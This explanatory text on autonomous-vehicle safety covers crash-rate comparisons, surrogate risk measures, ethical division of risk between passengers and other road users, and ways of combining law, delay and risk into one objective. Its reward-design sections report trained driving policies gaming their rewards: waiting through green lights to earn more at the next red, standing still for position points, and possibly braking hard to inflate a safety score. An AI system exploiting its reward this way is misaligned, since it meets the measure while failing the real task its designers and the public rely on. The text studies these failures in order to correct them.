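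A requirement that a self-driving car match the average human driver gets looser when people drive more dangerously. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* describes a rise in the American road death rate from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles early in the pandemic, partly because some people drove faster or while drunk. That rise would have loosened the requirement by 23%. The average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. In some tests, Waymo instead compares its system with a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the road. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

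The human benchmark is also a test of a whole fleet. A regulator can use it to decide whether to allow the vans on the road, but the designers can't use it to decide how fast a van should pass a parked lorry. For that, they still need a price or a ceiling on risk.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study by Kusano and colleagues for Waymo, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison to report on serious injuries. It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) without a driver, up to January 2025, and compares Waymo's crashes with police records for the same areas and road types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. Of the 11 types of crash, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell the most, by 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and no type was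 significantly more common. The reduction in suspected serious injuries was 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Waymo's more recent figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km). They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). These figures exclude motorways, and Waymo's cities get little snow.

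An independent study found a smaller advantage on a broader measure. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, read the crash reports that companies must file and counted the crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024, and none of Waymo's was fatal. The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

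Driverless cars' crashes cause fewer injuries partly because the cars are often empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of the driverless crashes in the federal data involved a car with nobody on board. In the sample he used to compare severity, 66% of human-driven crashes injured someone, against 28% of driverless ones. The driverless share rose to 44% when he counted only cars with a passenger, so occupancy explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes fell by 82% too. The delivery van would always be empty, so it would look good on any measure that includes its own occupants, but being empty would not make it safer for pedestrians.

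None of this applies to other systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, the van would crash on about one in 53 deliveries. Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

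### Too few deaths to learn from

Waymo says that it still hasn't driven enough to compare deaths. The reason is statistical. If a fleet causes r deaths per kilometre, its chance of driving d kilometres without a death is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−r × d)

At the human rate of 7.5 per billion km, this chance falls to 5% after about 400 million km. So a fleet needs to drive that far without killing anyone before its owner can claim, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American death rate of the time, and got 275 million miles, or about 440 million km.

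A single death would raise the requirement to about 630 million km. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering the first 400 million km without a death. The developers will also have changed the software many times by then, so the data from the early kilometres will be about older versions.

The shortage is worse for training. At the human rate, 500 vans making 20 runs a day would cause one death in about three and a half years, and a network can't learn from a single death which of its millions of decisions mattered. Developers can simulate dangerous scenes as often as they like, but they will only see how simulated pedestrians behave.

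### Stand-ins for risk

Developers therefore train on events that are far more common than deaths and that usually come before a crash. The best known stand-in is time to collision, which for two vehicles in the same lane is:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If the van drives at 50 km/h and is 25 m behind a cyclist doing 20 km/h, it will reach the cyclist in 3 seconds. The penalty can grow as this time shrinks, so the network gets a signal on almost every trip. Chen and colleagues list several related measures, including time headway, the time the van needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now.

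Each stand-in misses some dangers. If the van follows 2 m behind a car and both drive at 50 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. Time headway does catch this case, since the van is only 0.14 seconds behind. Time to collision also misses a pedestrian waiting on the kerb, because she is not on a collision course until she steps out. A time to collision of 2 seconds can precede a bump at 5 km/h or a crash at 80 km/h. Chen and colleagues try to fix this last problem by making the penalty depend on the weight of the surrounding vehicles, so their simulated car keeps a greater distance from lorries.

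A stand-in also becomes less reliable once the car is trained to raise it, as with the lane-keeping rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised. The van could keep its time to collision long by braking hard whenever a car ahead slows, which could lead the driver behind to hit it. Waymo's record shows no sign of this. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into its cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. But a developer would still have to check for such collisions, because a score based on the vehicle in front would not reveal them.

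### A test of a risk-aware reward

In simulation, adding a measure of risk to the reward reduces collisions. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) addressed a known failure in which a car waiting behind an obstacle loses points for every moment of delay, until driving into the obstacle would lose it fewer points than waiting. A larger collision penalty only postpones that moment. They therefore added the continuous penalty for risky driving that their earlier review recommended, and did not penalize the car for running out of time.

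The reward function gives full weight to progress, a quarter weight to staying near a desired speed and the middle of the lane, and a sixteenth to comfort. It deducts 1 point for breaking a traffic rule, 25 to 50 points for a collision, depending on speed, and 50 points for leaving the road.

The new part scores the space around the car using two margins. The first is fixed at 2 m lengthwise and half a metre to the side. The second grows with speed, like the safe gap in the German motorway rules, but is calculated as if the car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. At 4 m/s (14 km/h), this requires a clearance of 5.7 m from a stationary obstacle. The penalty is highest where the two bodies would touch and falls quickly beyond the desired clearance. For crossing traffic, the researchers replace the second margin with time to collision and ignore anything more than 7 seconds away.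 At any moment, the penalty is based only on the most dangerous neighbour.

They trained three versions in the CARLA simulator, at junctions without traffic lights, and tested them at three junctions not used in training. The table shows the results as shares of test runs.

| Traffic | Outcome | Rules and progress | With lane, speed and comfort | With risk as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half density | Collision | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
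| | Left the road | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| | Success | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Full density | Collision | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| | Left the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| | Success | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21% on average. This matches the average drop in percentage points from the second version to the third across three traffic densities. The relative drop in collisions is about 42%.

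The cars also left the road much more often than cars using the second version, which almost never did. The researchers call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a distance and finishing the trip. The improvement shrinks to about 11 percentage points if collisions and departures from the road are counted together. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on what lies beside the road, and the simulated junctions had no pedestrians on the pavement. The researchers also compared the reward only with simpler versions of it, and cars using the best version still crashed in nearly two out of five runs in full traffic.

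## Dividing risk between passengers and other road users

A price or a ceiling on risk limits how much danger the van creates, but it doesn't determine who bears that danger. Suppose a courier now rides in the van to carry the parcels into the shop. The van catches up with a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. If the van overtakes close to the kerb, it may hit the cyclist. Moving towards the centre line gives the cyclist more room but puts the courier at greater risk of a head-on collision with the lorry. The van could also wait behind the cyclist, which would reduce both risks but take longer.

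The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich points out in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* that ordinary decisions about braking and distance already determine which road user faces more risk.

### Four principles

Suppose the van can overtake in two ways. Manoeuvre A stays near the kerb and puts 4 units of risk on the cyclist and none on the courier. Manoeuvre B moves out and puts 2.5 units on each. A unit is some small amount of expected harm, and the figures are illustrative. The manoeuvres compare as follows under three principles.

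| Principle | What it measures | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | the sum of everyone's risk | 4 | 5 | A |
| Equal shares | the difference between the two risks | 4 | 0 | B |
| Protection of the worst off | the largest risk any one person bears | 4 | 2.5 | B |

The argument for minimizing total harm is that fewer people get hurt. A fleet that always chose B would cause a quarter more harm than one that always chose A. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the cyclist or the courier would also prefer A, because her average risk would be 2 units instead of 2.5. But most people know whether they cycle, and under A the cyclist bears all the risk while the courier gets to the shop sooner.

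Equal shares can rank a manoeuvre above one that is safer for everyone. If manoeuvre C puts 5 units of risk on each person, it ranks level with B and above A, although both people face less risk under A. Designers can therefore use equal shares only together with some measure of the total risk. Protecting the worst off avoids this problem, because the largest risk under C, 5 units, is higher than the largest under A. However, it would also require putting 3.9 units on each of fifty people to spare one person a risk of 4.

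A fourth principle gives less weight to the risk to whoever created the danger. If the cyclist has just ridden through a red light, the designers might count only half of her risk. The totals are then 2 for A and 3.75 for B, which widens the gap in A's favour. But the van brings far more danger to the street than a bicycle does. If the designers count only half of the courier's risk for that reason, the totals are 4 for A and 3.75 for B, so B becomes the better option. Any discount above 40% on the courier's risk has this effect. Before using the principle, designers therefore have to decide whether responsibility comes from breaking a rule or from travelling in a heavy vehicle, which the courier may not have chosen.

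### A planner that scores the division of risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) puts versions of all four principles into a cost function. The planner repeats four steps as the car drives.

The planner first generates candidate trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to each road user. A neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user, with a spread of probability around it. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability of a collision, p, and multiplies it by the estimated harm, H, which ranges from 0 to 1.

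The harm depends largely on how much the collision changes a road user's speed. When road users A and B collide, the change for A is:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the relative speed, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter of the two. If a 3-tonne van at 50 km/h hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 20 km/h in the same direction, her speed changes by 29 km/h and the van's by less than 1 km/h. If the van hits a 20-tonne lorry head-on and both are doing 50 km/h, the van's speed changes by 87 km/h and the lorry's by 13 km/h.

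An S-shaped curve then converts the change in speed and the area of impact into harm. The researchers used American crash records to fit one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

The risk to a person is the highest value of p × H at any moment of the trajectory. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same possible collision many times. The drawback, as with the worst margin for traffic rules, is that the measure doesn't account for how long the risk lasts.

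In the second step, the planner sorts the candidates into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It must choose from the highest level available. If overtaking the cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind her wouldn't, the car stays behind.

The third step gives each remaining candidate a cost. Normally this covers risk, comfort and progress, but if no valid trajectory exists, only risk counts. The risk part is:

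J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

- J_B is the average risk to all road users, which stands for least total harm.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, for equal shares.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, raised to a power of 1 or more, for protection of the worst off.
- J_R is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by a responsibility score r, which is at least 0 and always below 1.

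The fourth step is to carry out the cheapest candidate for one time step and plan again.

If only the cyclist and the courier count, J_B is 2 for A and 2.5 for B, and J_E is 4 for A and 0 for B. With equal weights on these two terms, their sum is 6 for A and 2.5 for B. A has the lower weighted sum only if the weight on average risk is more than eight times the weight on equality.

Unlike the measure in the table, J_M ignores probability. A head-on crash with the lorry counts the same whether its chance is one in ten or one in ten million. If that crash would hurt the courier more than the van would hurt the cyclist, J_M favours A, although protecting the person with the largest risk favours B. The researchers wanted a separate term for severity because expected harm can be modest even when a death is possible.

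The responsibility term appears to contain an error. In the 2022 text, J_B is an average but J_R is a sum. With five road users, J_B multiplies each person's risk by one fifth, so the two terms together reward the car for endangering anyone whose r is above 0.2. Geisslinger and colleagues intended to rule this out, and dividing J_R by the number of road users would do so.

The researchers assign responsibility for breaking traffic rules, for the mass of a vehicle and for failing to use the room available, as when a driver runs into the car ahead. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area that each person could reach lawfully and assigns them responsibility for a collision outside it. One purpose is to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road just because they know the car will stop. The researchers accept that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is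 running from danger or from a child who doesn't know the rule.

### How the planner performed

The researchers ran 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing planners. The scenarios covered towns, country roads and motorways. Some came from real recordings and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The researchers compared their planner, which weighted the principles equally, with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

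Since most risks were close to zero, the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Their planner put the car at only slightly more risk than the selfish planner did, and it greatly reduced the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car because a collision hurts them more.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers measured risk with the same model that the planner used to minimise it. The simulated accidents are a more independent check, and in them total harm to road users outside the car was similar for the two planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. They may be right, but the evidence that the planner would reduce harm to real cyclists is still weak.

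In February 2023 TUM (2023), the Technical University of Munich, announced plans to test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines three costs for a planner, which differ in whose risk they count. The egoistic cost counts only the risk to the car, the altruistic cost counts only the risk the car imposes on others, and the collective cost averages the two. If the lorry driver's risk is negligible, manoeuvre A has lower egoistic and collective costs than manoeuvre B, but a higher altruistic cost. An observer who saw the van pass close to the cyclist therefore couldn't tell whether its designers were selfish or were trying to minimise total harm.

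Reinforcement learning can also use such a penalty. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) trains a policy with one that combines the probability of a collision with its severity, and replays rare, dangerous events more often so that the policy learns from them. The researchers report that the policy reduced this risk compared with baseline methods and maintained driving performance in tests on recorded traffic that included pedestrians and cyclists. A regulator who wanted a different division of risk would probably have to ask for retraining, as with a new traffic law.

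### What people say they want

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others. Participants approved of such cars but were less keen to buy one, especially when they imagined family members on board. They also opposed regulations requiring cars to behave this way, and said such rules would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car at all.

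This creates a problem for regulators. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents. But if each buyer can choose, manufacturers have a reason to protect passengers over everyone else. The conflict may be milder than the main result suggests. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which reviews the six surveys behind the work, notes that participants who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths, and that most cars carry only one person. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, because they might not reflect how people actually behave.

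The largest survey was the Moral Machine, an online game that collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). Players saw a car that was about to kill one of two groups, for instance because its brakes had failed, and clicked the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

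Players most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a group made up largely of Latin American countries.

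Two less well-known findings bear most directly on the van. Players had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and a moderate one for sparing people who were crossing legally. Each preference was about equally strong across the three groups of countries that the researchers identified. But players from poorer countries or those with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, so a single worldwide value for the responsibility score r would fit some places badly.

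The argument for letting results like these set the weights is that the public bears the risk, and engineers have no special authority to divide it. Awad and colleagues add that a solution that ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights in their formula to a social consensus.

The players chose to take part, so they may not represent the public, and the researchers say their data should not be the final word. A representative sample would fix that but not the preference for saving executives over homeless people, which shows that a popular preference can be unfair. Players also knew for certain who would die, whereas the weights apply to risks. The van's designers need to know whether 4 units of risk to a cyclist are better than 2.5 to each of two people, and a preference for saving three lives over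 one doesn't answer that. In their surveys, Bonnefon and colleagues also found that people want different things as citizens and as buyers, so the answer depends on which role researchers ask about.

Surveys could still help choose between weights the law already permits, provided they ask about shares of risk and include people who mostly walk or cycle.

### Whether trolley dilemmas describe driving

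As the first section explained, Roff objected to the trolley problem because a car makes many decisions in sequence on uncertain information. Awad and colleagues concede part of this. They say that, to keep the project manageable, they assumed a car recognises everyone correctly and knows who will die, which they call technologically unrealistic. Dilemmas also leave out the minutes before the crash. A van that slows down when it can't see past a parked lorry may never have to choose between two victims, but a survey that starts with failed brakes gives the van's designers no reason to make it slow down.

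Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule for dilemmas, however rare they are. Nobody knows how rare dilemmas are, because drivers who die can't report whether they had a choice, and survivors may not have noticed one. More importantly, they point out that cars have to divide up risk even when harm is only possible.

The fleet of 500 vans from the previous section shows why this second point matters. If each van overtakes ten cyclists on every run, the fleet passes about 36 million a year. If passing 20 cm closer adds a 1 in 50 million chance of killing the cyclist on each pass, the closer passes will kill about three more cyclists every four years. Whoever set the distance has chosen who is more likely to die, even though no van faces a dilemma. An objective also ranks trajectories when all of them end in a crash, whether or not its designers thought about that case.

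The critics are right that a choice between certain deaths is a poor way to set a passing distance, but designers still have to choose how to divide risk between passengers and other road users.

### German and European rules

A German ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and carmakers' executives set out 20 rules in the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). It said that cars should first be designed so that dilemmas don't arise. If harm is unavoidable, human life comes before animals and property, so the van would have to prevent an injury even if that meant damaging itself and its parcels. The commission recognised that this simple priority could go wrong, for instance if a damaged tanker spills oil, but adopted it because it is workable and would help in most cases.

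Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This conflicts with the Moral Machine players' strong preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues don't conclude that the rule is wrong, but they warn that officials will have to justify it when a car kills a child in a dilemma. The rule also limits how accurate a harm model can be. Old people are more fragile, so a model that included age would predict more harm to them, and the car would steer away from them, which is the opposite of what most players wanted.

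The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet allows "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries". The commission reconciled these by comparing such programming to vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk at a time when nobody knows who will be harmed. The programming would have to reduce every road user's risk equally. An objective that always chose manoeuvre A would be hard to defend under that condition, because cyclists would bear all the remaining risk. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members couldn't agree on what the car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can't save them all.

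Under Rule 9, people who create the risks of traffic also must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This would prohibit the van from swerving onto the pavement to protect the courier. It is less clear whether a cyclist on the road counts as uninvolved.

The German government wrote part of this into law. The bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. The resulting act dates from 12 July 2021, according to a later Bundestag paper. The clause on personal characteristics covers only unavoidable danger to life, so it would not prevent the van from slowing down near children.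 It also doesn't specify how to divide small risks between a cyclist and a courier.

A European Commission expert group chaired by Bonnefon recommended comparing each type of road user's share of the harm with its share of time on the road (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*). If cyclists accounted for 6% of the hours and 12% of the deaths, their ratio would be 2, and regulators could require manufacturers to show how their cars would lower it. The cars might slow down near cyclists or give them more room, even if that left less room for other road users. The expert group saw this as correcting an existing inequality, not as valuing cyclists' lives more highly.

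The group added the condition that total harm to the other road users must not rise above its current level. In a single overtaking manoeuvre, whether the van may choose B therefore depends on how human drivers behave now. If the courier would bear 3 units of risk with a human at the wheel, the van may choose B, which gives him 2.5. If he would bear only 1 unit, B gives the cyclist room by putting too much risk on him, and the van would do better to wait behind her.

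The group declined to prescribe outcomes for dilemmas, and pointed out that nobody can say exactly when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. It proposed accepting whatever the car does in a dilemma by default, provided that the car followed the principles throughout the events leading up to the crash and that no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation. An investigator would therefore start with the van's speed and position several seconds before the crash. But the group set no weights for dividing risk, so until a regulator does, much of what the investigator finds will depend on the weights the manufacturer chose.

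## Combining law, time and risk in one objective

The designers can now put numbers on breaches of the law, delay and danger. They still need a rule for using those numbers to choose what the van does when it comes up behind the stopped lorry. Suppose the lorry will drive off in two minutes and the van has three options. All the figures are illustrative.

| Option | Delay | Distance over the line | Chance of a crash |
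|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 120 s | 0 m | 1 in 100 million |
| Cross slowly | 10 s | 20 m | 1 in a million |
| Cross fast | 4 s | 20 m | 3 in a million |

No option is best on everything, so the choice depends on how the designers combine the columns.

### Weighted sums

The most common method is to give each attribute a price and add up the results:

cost = w₁ × seconds of delay + w₂ × metres over the line + w₃ × chance of a crash

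At 1 cent a second, 2 cents a metre and $100,000 a crash, the costs are:

| Option | Delay | Line | Crash risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 120¢ | 0¢ | 0.1¢ | 120.1¢ |
| Cross slowly | 10¢ | 40¢ | 10¢ | 60¢ |
| Cross fast | 4¢ | 40¢ | 30¢ | 74¢ |

With a crash priced at $100,000, crossing slowly has the lowest total cost. A weighted sum always produces an answer and takes account of every difference between the options, but the answer depends on the prices. Crossing fast is cheapest if a crash is priced below $30,000, and waiting is cheapest if it is priced above about $707,000. If a life is valued at $13 million, a price of $100,000 implies that fewer than one crash in 130 is fatal. If one in 13 were fatal, which is possible for a collision with oncoming traffic, the price would be at least $1 million and the van should wait.

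The price of driving over the line is harder to justify, because nobody buys or sells it. The van waits if the price is above 5 cents a metre. At 2 cents it would also drive 500 m on the wrong side of an empty road to save 17 minutes, which the designers probably didn't consider when they were thinking about lorries. Halder and colleagues complain more generally that good weights vary from one scene to another and are easy to misread. Lercher and colleagues add that changing a single weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to audit.

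A weighted sum also rules out some compromises. Suppose one manoeuvre scores 0 for delay and 10 for risk, another scores 10 and 0, and a third scores 6 on both, where lower is better. With equal weights, the third totals 12 and the others total 10. Raising either weight increases the lead of one of the extreme manoeuvres over the third, so no choice of weights selects the compromise, even if most people would prefer it.

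### Products

Designers can instead start with the progress the van makes and multiply it by a factor for each violation:

score = progress × p₁ × p₂ × …

Each factor is 1 if the van follows the rule and lower if it doesn't. Suppose the designers measure progress over the next 150 seconds, and the van drives at 10 m/s once it is past the lorry. They set the factor for crossing the line at 0.8 and the factor for risk at 1 minus 100,000 times the chance of a crash.

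| Option | Progress | Line factor | Risk factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 300 m | 1 | 0.999 | 300 |
| Cross slowly | 1,400 m | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1,008 |
| Cross fast | 1,460 m | 0.8 | 0.7 | 818 |

Crossing slowly scores highest again, and waiting would win only if the line factor fell below 0.24. The factors are as arbitrary as the weights were. As long as no factor is zero, multiplying them ranks the options the same way as adding their logarithms.

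The two methods differ in how heavily they penalise a violation. When the penalty is a factor, it grows with the score, so crossing the line takes 280 m off a score of 1,400 m but only 20 m off a score of 100 m. A factor of zero for a crash wipes out the whole score, but it can't take away more than that. If the designers drop the risk factor and set the score to zero only when a crash happens, a 3 in a million chance of a crash lowers the average score by only three millionths of its value, and crossing fast wins by 1,168 to 1,120.

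The CARLA simulator's main benchmark metric, the driving score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that falls with every infraction. If each infraction halved the score, a car that completed the route would lose 50 points for the first and about 6 for the fourth, so avoiding another infraction would do little to improve the score of a car that had already committed several. A car that stopped after 30% of the route without an infraction would also score higher than one that finished with two, by 30 points to 25.

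### Training on route completion

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) used a product as a training reward, to replace summed rewards such as that of Roach, a popular planner for CARLA. Roach's reward gives the car points at each step for being close to a desired speed, position and direction. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets full points for speed. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some of the trained cars learned to wait through the green and collect more points at the next red. If a light were red for 50 seconds in every minute and each second at the desired speed earned a point, a car that never left would earn at least 50 points a minute. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but after training they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

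The replacement reward at each step is:

reward = percentage of the route completed in the step × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't earn more by waiting. The factors cover offences that a car may sometimes have to commit to avoid a crash, such as speeding. Because they multiply progress, they have no effect while the car is standing still. The researchers can extend a penalty over several steps to correct for this. A major infraction such as a collision ends the episode. T is then 1 for a collision or a red light, and 0 otherwise. The researchers kept T small so that a car that still drives badly doesn't learn to avoid driving altogether, the problem that Knox and colleagues described.

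Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards on 36 simulated routes, each 1 to 2 km long with 5 to 21 hazardous situations. They also varied the batch size, the number of recorded steps used for each update to the network. The table shows the average driving score over five training runs.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, the cars trained on Roach's reward learned to stand still on many routes, because doing so earned high reward for position and direction. The researchers suspect that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation that would otherwise help training escape this behavior. The simple reward did worse than Roach's with small batches, but it works with the large batches that make long training runs practical. With 300 million steps of experience the score reached 64, compared with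 31 for 10 million.

CaRL scored 42 points above Roach and 57 above Think2Drive, another learned planner. PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 73, but it received advance information about the hazards, and a real car would not have such information. All of these planners received the true positions of other road users instead of detecting them. On nuPlan, a benchmark that replays recorded traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 when other vehicles followed the recordings and 90.6 when they reacted to the car, the best results for a learned planner.

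The reward still does not fully capture what matters. A car that crashes loses the points for the rest of the route plus one more, so the penalty falls from 101 points at the start to 6 when 5% of the route is left. Hitting a pedestrian and running a red light on an empty road both end the episode with the same deduction. Route completion by itself also gives no credit for arriving sooner.

### Composite benchmark scores

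Chang and colleagues object that the weights in composite scores such as NAVSIM's only partly reflect the objectives' relative importance and don't establish which objective takes priority.

How much a collision lowers the score depends on whether the collision check is one of the terms in an average or multiplies the whole score. Suppose a score is the plain average of five checks. A car that hits someone but gets full marks on the other four checks would score 0.8, and so would a car that is perfect except that it never moves. If the collision check instead multiplies the average of the other four, the car that hits someone scores 0 and the stationary car scores 0.75. The second method ranks the two cars better, but it still gives a high score to a car that never moves.

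### Hard constraints

Some requirements don't seem suitable for trading at any price, so designers can make them conditions that every acceptable trajectory must meet:

minimise delay, subject to chance of a crash ≤ 2 in a million

This excludes crossing fast, and crossing slowly then scores best because it is quicker than waiting. If the designers also forbid the van to cross the line, only waiting is left. If they then limit the delay to 60 seconds, no option meets all three conditions, and the formula has no solution.

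Legislators can also write rules that conflict. Lercher and colleagues describe a ship that must hold its course because another vessel is overtaking it, but must also turn to starboard to give way to a third. Maritime collision regulations cover pairs of vessels and don't specify which duty takes priority when there are three.

Constraints are least helpful in an emergency. If a child runs out so close to the van that a collision is unavoidable, every trajectory breaks the rule against collisions. A planner that checks only whether a trajectory meets the rule then treats hitting her at 50 km/h as no worse than hitting her at 10 km/h.

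When no trajectory is fully acceptable, minimum-violation planning looks for the least bad one. In the system that Halder and colleagues describe, an ordinary planner first tries to meet every rule, and a second program may try to repair its plan. A minimum-violation planner chooses which rules to break only if both fail. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve the result and that, without approval, the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The planner still needs a way to decide which violations are least bad.

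### A strict order of priority

One way to combine law, time and risk is to rank them and choose between two options by the highest-ranked attribute on which they differ. A lower-ranked attribute matters only when the options are tied on every attribute above it. This removes the need to decide how many seconds of travel time a given risk is worth.

If risk comes first, the van waits, because waiting has the smallest chance of a crash, 1 in 100 million. It would make the same choice if the lorry stayed all day, provided that waiting didn't become more dangerous. Even if the risk grew in proportion to the wait, the van would wait for 3 hours and 20 minutes before crossing slowly became the safer choice.

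This paralysis arises because the van compares delays only when two measured risks are exactly equal, which almost never happens. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a trajectory with penalties of 3.005 on the more important rule and 100 on the less important one beats a trajectory with penalties of 3.006 and 2, although the difference on the more important rule is negligible.

Abouelazm and colleagues warn that if progress has the lowest priority, training may produce a car that never moves. They therefore use their ranking only to set weights, which decrease from progress to comfort. The objective is still a weighted sum, so a large gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of progress.

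Designers can keep the strict order and treat all risks below a threshold as equal. The table shows how the van's choice then depends on the threshold and on whether law or time ranks higher.

| Order of priority | Risks treated as equal | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, progress, line | none | wait |
| Risk, progress, line | below 2 in a million | cross slowly |
| Risk, progress, line | below 5 in a million | cross fast |
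| Risk, line, progress | below 2 in a million | wait |

The threshold is an arbitrary number of the kind that the strict order was supposed to avoid. A manoeuvre with a risk of 1.9 in a million counts as being as safe as waiting, while one with a risk of 2.1 in a million is rejected in favour of waiting, however much time it saves. If each of the 500 vans passed a lorry on all 20 of its daily runs at a risk just under 2 in a million, the fleet would have about one crash every 50 days.

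The threshold has to be fixed, because treating two risks as equal whenever they are close together, say within 2 in a million, can make the preferences circular. Suppose options A, B and C carry risks of 1, 2.5 and 4 in a million and take 30, 20 and 10 seconds. B beats A on time and C beats B on time, but A beats C on risk.

### Turning the order into one number

Halder and colleagues use several thresholds for most rules, which sort violations into the bands described earlier. Because each rule then has only a few possible values, they can pack a strict order into a single number. Their example is a car behind a broken-down vehicle, with avoiding a collision ranked first, progress second and staying in lane third. The cost is:

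cost = 32 × collision band + 4 × progress band + lane band

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, with the most progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The lane band never exceeds 3 and the progress band never exceeds 6, so together they can add at most 27 points, less than the 32 for a collision. The formula is a weighted sum whose weights are far enough apart to preserve the strict order.

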